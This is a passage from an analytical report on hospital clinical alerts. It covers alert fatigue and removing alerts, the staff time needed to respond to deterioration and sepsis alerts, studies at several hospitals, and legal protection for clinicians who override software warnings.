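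Shorter stays could also have caused the drop in dangerous combinations, rather than resulted from it. The researchers expected most interactions around the third day, when staff restart patients' regular medicines while ICU drugs continue. If more patients left before then for some other reason, fewer would have received such a combination.

The protocol did not list deaths as an outcome, although the national registry that supplied patient data recorded them. Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024), a press release from the university hospital that led the trial, states that tailored alerts improve patient safety. That is plausible, but the main result is a process outcome, a 12% fall in high-risk combinations. It doesn't mean 12% fewer injuries, because many patients who receive a risky combination come to no harm.

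### Did the benefit come from removing alerts?

Five of the nine units had used interaction alerts for at least four years before the trial. In these units, the intervention switched off the alerts that the panel had judged irrelevant, but doctors still saw alerts about duplicate orders and about interactions the panel had not assessed. The other four units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the intervention introduced some. The 12% therefore combines the effects of removing alerts and introducing them.

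A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all nine units counted equally. If R is the percentage fall in the five units that lost alerts and N is the fall in the four that gained them, then

(5 × R + 4 × N) ÷ 9 = 12%

The protocol cites a systematic review in which software and other information technology reduced interactions by 15% to 29%. The table uses figures from that range for the four units with new alerts.

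| Fall in the four units that gained alerts | Implied fall in the five that lost alerts |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 10% |
| 20% | about 6% |
| 27% | none |

The new alerts could thus account for the whole result, or for a little over half of it if they did only as well as the weakest systems in the review. These figures are only illustrations, because the units differed in size and the 12% is uncertain. Even so, the trial's overall result doesn't establish that fewer alerts make doctors more attentive, though the trial is often taken as evidence that they do.

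In their protocol, Bakker and colleagues planned to consider earlier use of alerts as a factor in the analysis. This could correct for the five units having started with fewer dangerous combinations, but would not by itself estimate a separate effect for each group. A hospital that already has too many alerts would learn most from the effect in those five units alone. Their override rates would also help, because if doctors there began overriding fewer of the relevant alerts after the irrelevant ones disappeared, that would be good evidence that fatigue had been part of the problem.

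The trial is also weak evidence for letting individual clinicians choose their alerts. A national panel wrote the list, units could propose only small changes, which the researchers expected to be rare, and no doctor could set a personal filter. The trial therefore supports fitting alerts to a type of ward, which also looked like the more promising level in Rotterdam. The researchers published their lists of interactions to keep and to drop, so other ICUs can start from those without convening a panel.

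The trial's main outcome counted only the combinations on the panel's high-risk list, so it could not show whether doctors gave more of the other combinations once the warnings were removed. The main result is therefore evidence only about the alerts that stayed, so the case for removing the others depends largely on the panel's judgement.

That judgement was probably sound for most of the 53 interactions, but a hospital should not extend it to alerts the panel kept. *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions* reports documented clinical consequences in 32 of 50 episodes in which ICU patients had received drug combinations from the two most serious grades of a commercial database. Many of the alerts in that ICU concerned sedatives given with strong painkillers, which together predictably depress brain activity. Doctors often want some of that effect,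 so a documented consequence is not always an injury that an alert would have prevented. Even so, 32 of 50 is too many for a hospital to dismiss all such alerts as unimportant.

### Replacing an alert instead of deleting it

A hospital can also remove an alert and serve its purpose another way. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York State tried this with a Covid-19 alert. The alert interrupted anyone who opened the chart of a patient with even one possible symptom and reminded them to order infection precautions. By 2022 it was the health system's most frequent interruptive alert, appearing about 8,200 times a week. The infection-prevention staff opposed removing it without a replacement because they feared fewer patients would get the right precautions.

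The informatics team changed the alert in three steps. In October 2022 it added a button for people who were not on the patient's care team. Alerts increased, partly because the button dismissed the alert only until the person next opened the chart. In February 2023 the team raised the threshold from one symptom to two. In late March it removed the alert from the wards, emergency departments and urgent care, and built the reminder into the order for a Covid test. If the clinician ordering the test recorded that the patient had symptoms, the software added the precautions to the order unless they were already in place. The old alert continued only in outpatient clinics.

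| | Original alert | Two-symptom threshold | Order panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic inpatients with precautions ordered | 23% | 14% | 61% |

Alerts fell to 1,449 a week. Clinicians initially ordered precautions an average of 19.7 minutes after the test, but with the new order panel they ordered them 1.3 minutes before the test.

The drop from 23% to 14% is the clearest sign in these studies that making an alert rarer can worsen care. Clinicians seem to have ignored the original alert for most patients, but it may still have prompted some useful orders. Fading concern about Covid could also have caused the drop, and the hospital had no control group. Even so, the infection-prevention staff's objection was reasonable. If the project had stopped after the second step, it could have reported a reduction in alerts even though fewer patients had precautions.

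The 61% is impressive, but the comparison somewhat favours the new design. The hospital measured precautions only among patients whose clinician had ordered a Covid test and marked them as symptomatic, which is when the new panel worked. Both the panel and the results left out patients tested before they arrived. The panel also added the order for the clinician, and a passive line of text might have had far less effect. The study did not measure whether fewer patients or staff caught Covid in the hospital.

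### Have hospitals found harm after switching alerts off?

Hardly any studies have looked for injuries after a hospital switched off alerts, so the lack of reported harm is not very reassuring. Most studies checked whether clinicians changed their behaviour. Nationwide's check on tobacco histories, for example, involved a task with little immediate risk.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* concerns alerts more closely tied to possible injury. The researchers removed two types of prescribing alert, one about powerful drugs and one about multiple prescriptions, which together had appeared about 13,000 times a month. They found no significant difference between the trends in prescriptions before and after the change. This suggests that most of the alerts had not affected prescribing, which is consistent with 55% of surveyed physicians admitting that they dismissed alerts unread.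 But if one alert in 1,000 had stopped a dangerous prescription, the hospital would have lost 13 useful warnings a month, too few to show up in its overall prescribing.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics across the country, carried out a much larger programme on inbox notifications (Shah and colleagues, *BMJ Quality & Safety*, 2019). These messages tell primary-care clinicians about test results and other events. The department restricted the types of notification that its facilities could make compulsory, and trained clinicians to customise and process the rest. The average clinician then received somewhat fewer notifications a day. The main danger of such a change is that a clinician misses an abnormal result and a patient's cancer, for example, goes undiagnosed for months. The evaluation measured the number of notifications but not missed results,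 which few organisations other than a national health system have enough patients to study.

Sometimes researchers find little evidence that an alert prevented harm. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* examined a warning about drugs that can prolong the QT interval, similar to the one that nobody in Rotterdam wanted to remove. A prolonged QT interval developed in 16.7% of patients when the alert appeared and in 8.5% when it did not, presumably because the rule picked out patients already at high risk. The researchers found no significant effect of the alert, either for any single drug or overall (P = 0.88). If the alert really has no effect, removing it would do patients little harm. But the study was observational, and the patients with and without alerts differed so much that a hospital can't be confident of this.

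### How many cases without harm are enough?

A hospital that switches off an alert and then sees no injuries may simply not have watched enough patients. Suppose that each patient who would have triggered the alert has a probability p of harm without it. The chance of seeing no harm among n such patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

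When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n, the same limit as for a doctor who has seen only false alerts. After 300 patients without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 patients without harm.

Only patients who would have triggered the alert count towards n. A hospital may admit 50,000 people a year, but if only 200 of them receive a certain pair of drugs, a year without harm still leaves an upper limit of 1.5% on the risk of harm, which is too high to be reassuring if the interaction can be fatal.

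Someone must also search for harm rather than rely on incident reports, because a clinician who doesn't know about a drug interaction will not connect it with the patient's bleeding or kidney failure. If staff report only a share s of harmful events, and none are reported among n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/(s × n). For 3,000 patients, that limit is 0.1% if staff report every event and 1% if they report one in ten.

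The 3/n rule applies only when no harm is observed. Some patients are harmed even with the alert on, so the hospital has to compare the rates of harm with and without it. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000 at the usual significance level. It would need more if it randomised whole units instead of individual patients. The Dutch trial had fewer than 10,000 patients in total, so it could easily have missed a doubling of a harm that rare.

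Hospitals can search for injuries more easily with the method Bakker and colleagues planned for counting adverse drug events. Software looks for triggers that may point to an injury, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a prescription for an antidote. Reviewers could read only the charts of patients who had a trigger, although they would miss any injury that didn't set one off. Hospitals that remove the same alert could also pool their cases.

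A hospital can still justify removing alerts that have some value, because low-value alerts may harm patients by distracting clinicians. Suppose it keeps 2,000 of its better alerts a year and removes 10,000 others, of which 1 in 1,000, or ten in total, would have prevented an injury. Patients are no worse off if clinicians respond better to the remaining alerts and prevent ten more injuries of equal severity. That would require the share of remaining alerts that prevent an injury to rise by half a percentage point.

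Removing common alerts about minor problems is a reasonable risk, and the hospital will soon have enough cases to check whether it was a mistake. The risk is not worth taking with an alert for a rare interaction that can kill, because the alert adds almost nothing to clinicians' workload and the hospital might wait decades for enough cases to learn that removing it was wrong.

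## Time and staff to act on alerts

Even after a hospital removes poor alerts, clinicians still have to act on the ones that remain. A nurse may be allowed to reject a warning that a patient is getting worse, but without time to examine the patient, the nurse can only guess whether the warning is right.

### How many hours the alerts take

The staff time that a set of alerts requires is

hours needed = alerts × minutes per assessment ÷ 60

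The hypothetical sepsis alert used earlier fired 135 times among 1,000 patients, and 40 of those alerts were correct. At 20 minutes each, staff need 45 hours to assess them all. If they have only 30 hours, they can assess 90 alerts. Taking the alerts in no particular order, they will reach about 27 of the 40 patients with correct alerts and miss the other 13. Staff could instead spend 13 minutes on every alert, but hurried assessments would probably lead to more mistakes.

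The table compares the two thresholds from the earlier example when staff time runs short.

| Staff hours available | Patients with sepsis reached, lower threshold (135 alerts) | Patients with sepsis reached, higher threshold (about 58 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 | about 27 | 30 |
| 20 | about 18 | 30 |
| 10 | about 9 | about 15 |

With less than about 34 hours of staff time, staff find more sepsis using the higher threshold, even though its alerts miss more cases. A committee therefore needs to know how many people will be on duty to respond before it chooses a threshold. If staff always start with the highest scores, the lower threshold is no longer at a disadvantage, because they reach the same patients first under either threshold. Ranking alerts by score can therefore make up for some of the shortage of staff time.

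Total hours also hide the problem of timing. Suppose one nurse handles all the alerts and can assess three an hour. If alerts arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, the simplest model of a queue gives an average wait, before the nurse starts on an alert, of

λ ÷ [3 × (3 − λ)] hours

With 1.5 alerts an hour, the wait is 20 minutes. With 2.7, it is three hours, even though the nurse is still free for a tenth of the shift. A nurse who must respond quickly therefore needs a lot of spare time, which can look like waste in a hospital's budget.

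Unanswered alerts can also add to nurses' workload. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, the software reminded the patient's nurse after 15 minutes without a reply and alerted the senior nurse on the ward after 30. This is a sensible safeguard for one missed alert, but on an understaffed ward it adds alerts when nurses are busiest.

### Two trials with nearly the same algorithm

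Researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a 1,250-bed teaching hospital in St. Louis, ran two randomised trials of alerts for deteriorating patients. They sent the alerts to ward nurses in the first trial and, in the second, to a rapid response team, a small group that goes to patients who suddenly worsen outside intensive care.

Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration*, used a statistical model to predict which patients on general medical wards would need to move to intensive care. The model had 36 inputs, such as breathing rate, oxygen level and blood pressure, and tracked how they changed over the previous 24 hours. The researchers set its threshold partly to limit nurses' workload, accepting a sensitivity of about 40% to keep alerts to one or two per ward per day.

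For the trial, researchers sorted eight wards into four pairs with similar alert rates and randomly picked one ward from each pair. On the chosen wards, the software paged the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. The nurse had instructions to assess the patient and phone the doctor, or to call the response team if the patient was already much worse. On the other four wards, the software recorded alerts without sending them.

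The alerts picked out sicker patients. Among patients with an alert, 15.2% moved to intensive care and 10.4% died, compared with 2.9% and 1.2% of patients without one. But patients did no better on the wards where nurses received the alerts.

In *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (2014), Kollef, Chen and colleagues sent the alerts to the nurse on the hospital's response team. Until 2012, the hospital had borrowed this nurse from an intensive care unit whenever a call came in. By the time of the trial, the nurse had no other clinical duties and had instructions to respond to every alert within 20 minutes. The team's other members were a trainee doctor and a respiratory therapist.

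The algorithms were almost identical. Both papers describe 36 inputs, the same threshold and a C statistic of 0.8834. The C statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who will need intensive care than to one who will not.

| | Alerts to charge nurses | Alerts to the response team |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to December 2011 | January to May 2013 |
| Randomised | 8 wards | 571 patients |
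| Patients with alerts (sent / not sent) | 1,194 / 1,159 | 286 / 285 |
| Moved to intensive care | 16% / 14% | 17.8% / 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 11% / 10% | 7.3% / 7.7% |
| Median stay in days | 7.07 / 6.92 | 4.5 / 5.3 |

Of these differences, only the shorter stay in the second trial was statistically significant (P = 0.038). Length of stay was one of several secondary outcomes, so the difference could be due to chance.

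A shortage of staff time does not obviously explain the first result. Patients with an alert had an average of 1.8 each, which works out at about 1.6 alerts per ward per day. At 20 minutes each, that is about half an hour's work. But a charge nurse running a whole ward may not have that time when the pager goes off. Bailey and colleagues did not check whether the nurses made the calls or whether doctors acted afterwards. They also suggest that the alerts may have given the nurses no new information.

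The response team did change some care. Its nurse called the doctor about 28.7% of patients in the intervention group and 19.6% in the control group. More intervention patients had their oxygen levels monitored. Intervention patients were also less likely to receive new antibiotics (32.2% compared with 42.5%), a difference Kollef and colleagues could not explain.

The second trial was too small to show whether a dedicated nurse saves lives. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in intensive care transfers from 20% to 12%, a very large effect. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from about half to 76% higher. Patients in both groups were on the same wards, where nurses could call the response team themselves and did so for 16.5% of the control group. Transfers are also hard to interpret, because a good response to an alert may be to move the patient to intensive care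 early.

The second trial also shows how easily a hospital can underestimate the work. From earlier testing, the researchers expected 75 of every 1,000 patients to have an alert and 40% of those to need intensive care. In the trial, 121 per 1,000 had an alert, and only about 18% of those moved to intensive care. A hospital that had planned its staffing from the test figures would have provided about 60% of the staff time required. The estimates were probably wrong because the researchers had tested the model on a single 24-hour period per patient, while the live software rescored patients whenever new data arrived, creating more chances for a false alert.

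Simpler before-and-after studies of automatic calls to response teams have had better results. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) found that calls at a British district hospital rose from 405 to 524, while deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. In *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022) found that resuscitations at a Saudi hospital fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient days. Both hospitals replaced ward nurses' manual readings and calls with automatic ones, so the studies can't separate the effect of better detection from that of a faster response. They also can't separate either effect from other changes over time.

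The same uncertainty applies to *Mortality and Length of Stay Trends* (Kollef, Heard and colleagues, 2016), which reports that deaths on eight general medical units fell from year to year through 2014, after the hospital introduced a response system and then the alerts. *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, a physician's commentary, argues that the alerts diverted staff time without adding to what the response system already achieved, and that only a better alert would help. The two trials can't rule this out, because neither tested a more accurate model.

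### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The largest study of a staffed alert programme comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which runs 21 hospitals. Its Advance Alert Monitor calculates hourly the risk that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and sends an alert when that risk reaches 8%. At this threshold, the model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and detects 49% of deteriorations (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*).

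Ward staff do not see the scores. Nurses at a remote centre review the patient's chart after each alert and contact a response nurse at the hospital if needed. The response nurse does a structured assessment and contacts the patient's doctor, who decides whether to start a rescue protocol, move the patient to intensive care, or request an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurses then monitor the patient and check that staff follow the programme's standards. Every hospital has response nurses on duty at all hours who have no regular patients of their own.

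Kaiser introduced the programme at two pilot hospitals and then, one after another, at the remaining 19. The study covers those 19 and compares 15,487 stays that triggered an alert after a hospital adopted the programme with 28,462 stays before adoption that would have triggered one. The order of the first three hospitals was random, but Kaiser chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons, such as where its implementation teams could go next.

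Within 30 days of an alert, 15.8% of patients in the programme died, compared with 20.4% of those outside it. After adjusting for patients' illnesses, the hospital and trends over time, Escobar and colleagues estimated that patients in the programme had a 16% lower risk of death (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). They estimated the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 26 patients with an alert. Patients in the programme were also less likely to enter intensive care (relative risk 0.91).

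Extra attention to patients with alerts could have harmed other patients, so the researchers checked the 504,889 stays without an alert. Deaths did not rise (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). These patients left hospital very slightly more slowly, which could mean staff had a little less time for them.

Unadjusted deaths fell at all 19 hospitals, so a fluke at one or two sites is unlikely to explain the result. But a general improvement in care would also reduce deaths at every hospital, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of its effect. The analysis also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. This probably favoured the programme, because all 19 hospitals were using it in the last weeks of the study. The bias was likely small, since a survival analysis that allowed for incomplete follow-up gave nearly the same result (hazard ratio 0.83).

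It is unclear why fewer patients died in the programme. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave, or how often care directives changed. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that doesn't explain the lower mortality. The researchers could not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture as the cause, or separate the model's contribution from that of the nurses and protocols.

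Kaiser's success and the failures at Barnes-Jewish don't show that dedicated nurses made the difference, because the second Barnes-Jewish trial also had a dedicated response nurse. A better algorithm is not the obvious explanation either, since Kaiser's model had a lower C statistic (0.82), though the two hospitals' figures come from different patients and different ways of testing. The second trial's result is compatible with a 16% fall in deaths. The first trial is harder to reconcile with an effect that large. Its counts give a relative risk of death of 1.05, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.34 that would be wider after allowing for differences between wards. Together, the studies suggest that paging a busy charge nurse achieves little, but they leave open how much a dedicated team adds.

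### The unrecorded work behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis among patients in the emergency department. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a rapid response nurse watches the results on a tablet and passes a high-risk result to the patient's emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat for sepsis. If treatment begins, the application tracks it until it is complete.

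The nurses had to do much more than make a telephone call. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this repair work, meaning the effort to restore working relationships and routines that a new system has disrupted. Rapid response nurses did most of it. They had to tell doctors who ranked above them that a patient might have a condition the doctors had not diagnosed, and to word this so that the doctors would listen. *Disruption and Repair*, a recorded Data & Society talk with a Duke nurse practitioner and a programme manager, adds that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules.

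Elish and Watkins argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued. If a hospital counts only the visible work, the capacity formula underestimates the staff time needed. If a nurse spends 20 minutes per alert on the chart and call, and another ten finding the right moment and dealing with the doctor's reaction, the 135 alerts in the earlier example take 67.5 hours instead of 45.

These observations show what kind of work the alerts created, but not how much. Elish (2018), an earlier paper from the same project, drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at one institution. The researcher was collaborating with the tool's designers. Fieldwork like this also can't show whether the model helped patients, because an experienced nurse who regularly calls the emergency department about sepsis might improve treatment even with a crude list of patients. To find out, a hospital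 would have to give the same nurses a list from the model and a list from a simple rule, and compare the results.

### Predictive alerts without a separate team

Many hospitals have no remote nurses and send predictive alerts to the staff already caring for the patient. At Stanford Hospital, an alert went to both the patient's nurse and doctor, who were instructed to meet briefly and work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the alert threshold had a positive predictive value of 20% and a sensitivity of 20%. Staff would hold five meetings for every alert that correctly predicted deterioration. If each meeting took ten minutes, each correct alert would take 100 minutes of staff time, split between a nurse and a doctor who both have other patients.

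Hospitals can also use predictions to decide how to assign staff. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related studies, describes how charge nurses and bedside nurses in Canada used risk information from the CHARTwatch system to plan monitoring and assign patients. A charge nurse can make time for the two sickest patients before either has a crisis by assigning them to different nurses. This works only if the charge nurse has enough nurses and the authority to change assignments.

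In a trial published in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to work with or without an early warning system. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the system used a machine-learning algorithm to process nurses' documentation in real time. Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

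This trial supports a better algorithm more directly than it supports extra staff, because the researchers assigned units to the warning system, not to different staffing levels. But the system also depends on nurses having time to record their concerns. When they are too busy, the algorithm has less data, so its warnings could become less reliable on the most understaffed wards.

### Wearable monitors

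On a general ward, nurses usually measure vital signs every four to six hours, taking about five minutes per patient. Wearable sensors could save nurses that time by measuring continuously, but they also produce many more readings that can trigger an alert. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviews 67 studies from 19 countries, 48 of which examined alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four.

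The negative findings were mostly false alarms, interruptions and extra work, not harm to patients. Still, some nurses began to ignore alarms, and some hospitals switched them off because alarms had exhausted their staff in the past. Studies with good results usually came from hospitals that actively managed their alerts. Some cut the number of alerts by more than 90% by changing thresholds, averaging readings, or requiring an abnormal value to persist before an alert fired.

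The effect on workflow was more favourable, with 22 of 36 studies reporting benefits, 11 mixed effects and three mainly negative effects. Nurses gained time when the sensors replaced manual rounds and entered readings directly in the record, but lost time when the hospital kept the manual rounds or when they had to charge, reconnect and reattach the devices. A hospital that adds monitors without stopping an older task therefore probably reduces its capacity to respond to alerts.

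Estimates of the time saved vary too widely to use for staffing plans. One study in the review reported savings of about three nursing hours a day on a 36-bed unit, or five minutes per patient. Another reported savings of 50 to 58 minutes per patient per day, about ten times as much.

The counts also call for caution because Shaw and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. Their selection figures don't add up either, since they assessed 119 full reports, excluded 78 and included 67. A planned trial at West Middlesex University Hospital in London could provide stronger evidence. Under its protocol, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, all 200 patients will wear the sensors but staff will receive alerts for only half of them, which separates the effect of the alerts from that of the devices.

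### What a screening team costs

Most of the cost of a response team comes from keeping somebody available, whether or not there is an alert. At Kaiser's rate of one alert a day for every 35 patients, a hospital with 210 ward patients would have six alerts a day. Assessing them at 20 minutes each would take two hours, but a response nurse must be on duty for all 24. That is 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. Response nurses also handle other emergencies, so the alerts account for only part of this cost.

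Remote screening is easier for hospitals to share. Kaiser spread the cost of its centre across 21 hospitals, though Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals may not be able to afford this. A small independent hospital would have to join with others or give the work to existing staff. Pharmacists could do it, as they did in a randomised trial of sepsis alerts at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

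Screening also adds a step, which can increase the total work. Let s be the minutes a remote nurse needs to review a chart, f the share of alerts passed on, and b the minutes for a bedside assessment. Then

hours needed = alerts × (s + f × b) ÷ 60

If screening takes a remote nurse 5 minutes per alert (s) and responding takes a bedside nurse 20 (b), passing on half of the 135 alerts cuts total staff time from 45 hours to about 34, of which 22.5 are at the bedside. Passing on 90% raises the total to about 52 hours. Screening saves staff time overall only if s is less than (1 − f) × b, where f is the fraction of alerts passed on. In this example, that means passing on fewer than three alerts in four. A hospital might accept a higher total to save the time of bedside nurses, who are often the hardest to spare. The hospital also has to check the alerts that remote nurses dismiss, because a chart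 may not show what is obvious to someone in the room.

Whoever funds the time to act on alerts, some of the work falls to other staff. Remote nurses call response nurses, who in turn call doctors. At Duke, rapid response nurses took on work that helped the emergency department treat its patients. The financial case for wearables also rests on incomplete accounting of costs. Shaw and colleagues found 18 studies that claimed economic value, mostly from saved labour, but only two that formally evaluated costs. One estimated a roughly 70% chance that the devices saved money. The other estimated a saving of about €622 per patient, but it relied on past records and did not include a full cost-effectiveness analysis.

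### Does a screening team take authority away from the bedside?

A screening team gives some clinicians more authority and others less. Kaiser's remote nurses can dismiss an alert and have the time to do so carefully, which few ward nurses have. Kaiser Permanente's press release *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) presents the screening as a way to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. But ward nurses can't reject, question or learn from a score that they never see. The remote nurses also check whether hospital staff follow the programme's standards, which is a form of outside supervision.

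Doctors at Kaiser keep their authority over treatment and benefit from hearing about a patient after a nurse has made an assessment. Ward nurses gain time but lose their say over which alerts deserve attention. At Duke, rapid response nurses became responsible for getting a doctor to consider sepsis, but the doctor still made the decision. Much of the repair work came from having to persuade doctors without having authority over them.

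Hospitals have good reason not to rely on the bedside nurse alone to notice that a patient is deteriorating. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* notes that traditional response systems depend on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm, while high-reliability industries build in a second route in case the first fails. A nurse is most likely to miss a deteriorating patient when the ward is busiest, and a remote team can still notice the patient then. That protection probably matters more to patients than whether the ward nurse saw the score first.

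A hospital can use this second route and still involve bedside staff. Ward nurses could look up a patient's score whenever they want, without receiving interruptive alerts, and could call the response team even when the score is low. Those calls remain essential because Kaiser's model misses about half of all deteriorations. Nurses could also tell the remote team when an alert was wrong and why, and sit on the committee that sets the threshold. They know how long an assessment takes on their ward at night, and the committee needs this information to work out how many alerts the staff can handle.

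## Protection for clinicians who override

Clinicians who have time to assess an alert may still follow one they believe is wrong. Some need another person's permission to override it. Others fear that their employer will discipline them, hold a high override rate against them, or leave them to take the blame if the patient is harmed. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to address these problems, but the protections in their bills and laws differ.

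### A sepsis alert on a cancer ward

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California who had cared for cancer patients for 15 years. An alert warned that one of her patients might have sepsis, but she was sure it was wrong. The patient had leukaemia, a blood cancer that can raise the white-cell count, and the alert treated a high count as a sign of infection.

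The hospital required nurses to follow a protocol once the alert fired. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval, but she told the newspaper she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried some risk of infection and added to the bill.

This is one nurse's account, and it doesn't show how often UC Davis disciplined anyone. The hospital had a reason for its rule, because people with leukaemia catch serious infections easily and a blood test does far less harm than a missed case of sepsis. But a nurse in Beebe's position has little reason to challenge the alert, because she has to find and persuade a doctor, and she still carries the risk if she and the doctor are both wrong.

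Nobody has reliable figures on how common this is. An August 2026 poll of 202 nurses by the market-research firm Black Book is weak evidence. Even if the sample was random, a result near 50% could be off by about seven percentage points, and nurses' answers can't show whether an override was sound or why a manager acted.

The effect of a penalty is easier to see in a simple model. Let q be the probability, once the nurse has examined the patient, that the alert is right. If needless tests harm the patient by W and a missed case harms the patient by M, overriding is better for the patient when

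q < W ÷ (W + M)

A nurse who considered only the personal consequences would override when

q < c ÷ (c + b)

where c is the trouble that needless tests cause the nurse and b is the penalty for a wrong override. Suppose that a missed case is ten times as harmful as needless tests. The nurse should then override whenever the chance of sepsis is below about 9%. If the penalty is 100 times as bad as the trouble of drawing blood, the nurse will do so only below about 1%. Patients between those two figures get tests they would be better off without.

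Real nurses also care about their patients, so their decisions will fall somewhere between the two thresholds. Removing the penalty altogether would also create a problem, because nurses would then have a reason to skip the blood test whenever the ward was busy. The law therefore has to protect honest overrides but not careless ones, and the bills differ in how well they do that.

### What an override rate reveals about a clinician

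Record software can log who answered each alert and how. Hospitals need these logs to find faulty rules, and the Iowa team used them to identify the ten clinicians who snoozed the blood-clot alert most often. Clinicians have more to fear when managers use the same logs to rate individuals.

A nurse's override rate is a poor basis for discipline. If 100 equally good nurses each saw 20 sepsis alerts a year and had a 70% chance of rightly overriding each one, luck alone would give three or four of them a rate of 90% or more. A nurse who looks after people with leukaemia also probably sees more false sepsis alerts than a nurse on a surgical ward, and should override more. Nurses who know that a manager is watching their rate can lower it by following alerts they would otherwise have rejected.

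Reading the charts behind a sample of overrides is fairer than relying on a list of percentages, because the reviewer can see what the nurse knew at the time. But it takes far longer, and a hospital has to pay someone to do it.

### How jurors judge a rejected warning

A clinician who keeps their job after a wrong override may still face a lawsuit. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested how ordinary people judge such cases. Participants acted as jurors in a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the abnormality than when the system had missed it too.

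Some participants also learned how often the system was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient. A hospital that measures the positive predictive value of its alerts therefore has evidence that could help its staff in court. For example, jurors may judge a nurse less harshly for rejecting a sepsis alert if they know that 70% of the hospital's sepsis alerts are false.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that varied the AI's treatment advice and whether doctors followed it. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard treatment more favourably than doctors who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment, and giving the standard one, brought no similar benefit. If real jurors think this way, doctors have a legal reason to follow the software when it recommends standard care,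 but gain little legal protection by rejecting it when it recommends something unusual.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, jurors in real trials hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and many cases settle before a jury hears them. Both studies also concerned doctors who chose a diagnosis or a treatment, so they are only indirect evidence of how jurors would judge a nurse who dismisses an alert. Every case in the experiments ended badly for the patient. Clinicians who correctly ignore false alarms don't end up in front of a jury for it, so jurors see only the overrides that look worst in hindsight.

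### The Right to Override Act

The most detailed proposal is the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), which Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its health committee. The bill covers both software based on clinical guidelines and models trained on data, so it would probably apply to many ordinary drug warnings as well as to sepsis scores.

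Every employer that uses such software would need a policy that lets clinicians override it "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient. This depends on the clinician's own judgement at the time, whether or not it later proves correct. Requiring a nurse to get a doctor's approval first would be hard to reconcile with this clause. But the clause applies only to decisions within the clinician's scope of practice, and a hospital could argue that a nurse may not decline tests that a doctor has ordered through a protocol.

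The same clause could weaken hard stops, even those for orders that are almost never right, because the bill has no exception for them. Letting a pharmacist lift a stop within a minute might count as a timely override, but a stop that nobody can lift would not allow one.

The bill also restricts the sharing of override data about a particular clinician, or about a group small enough for others to guess who is in it. This would make it harder for managers to rank staff by override rate. The bill doesn't stop the hospital from collecting the data, and it doesn't specify whether passing a name from one department to another counts as sharing. If that counts, the Iowa team could still have counted each clinician's snoozes but might not have been able to give the ten names to anyone who could talk to those clinicians. The bill lets hospitals review how the software performs, so they could still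 look for bad rules in pooled data.

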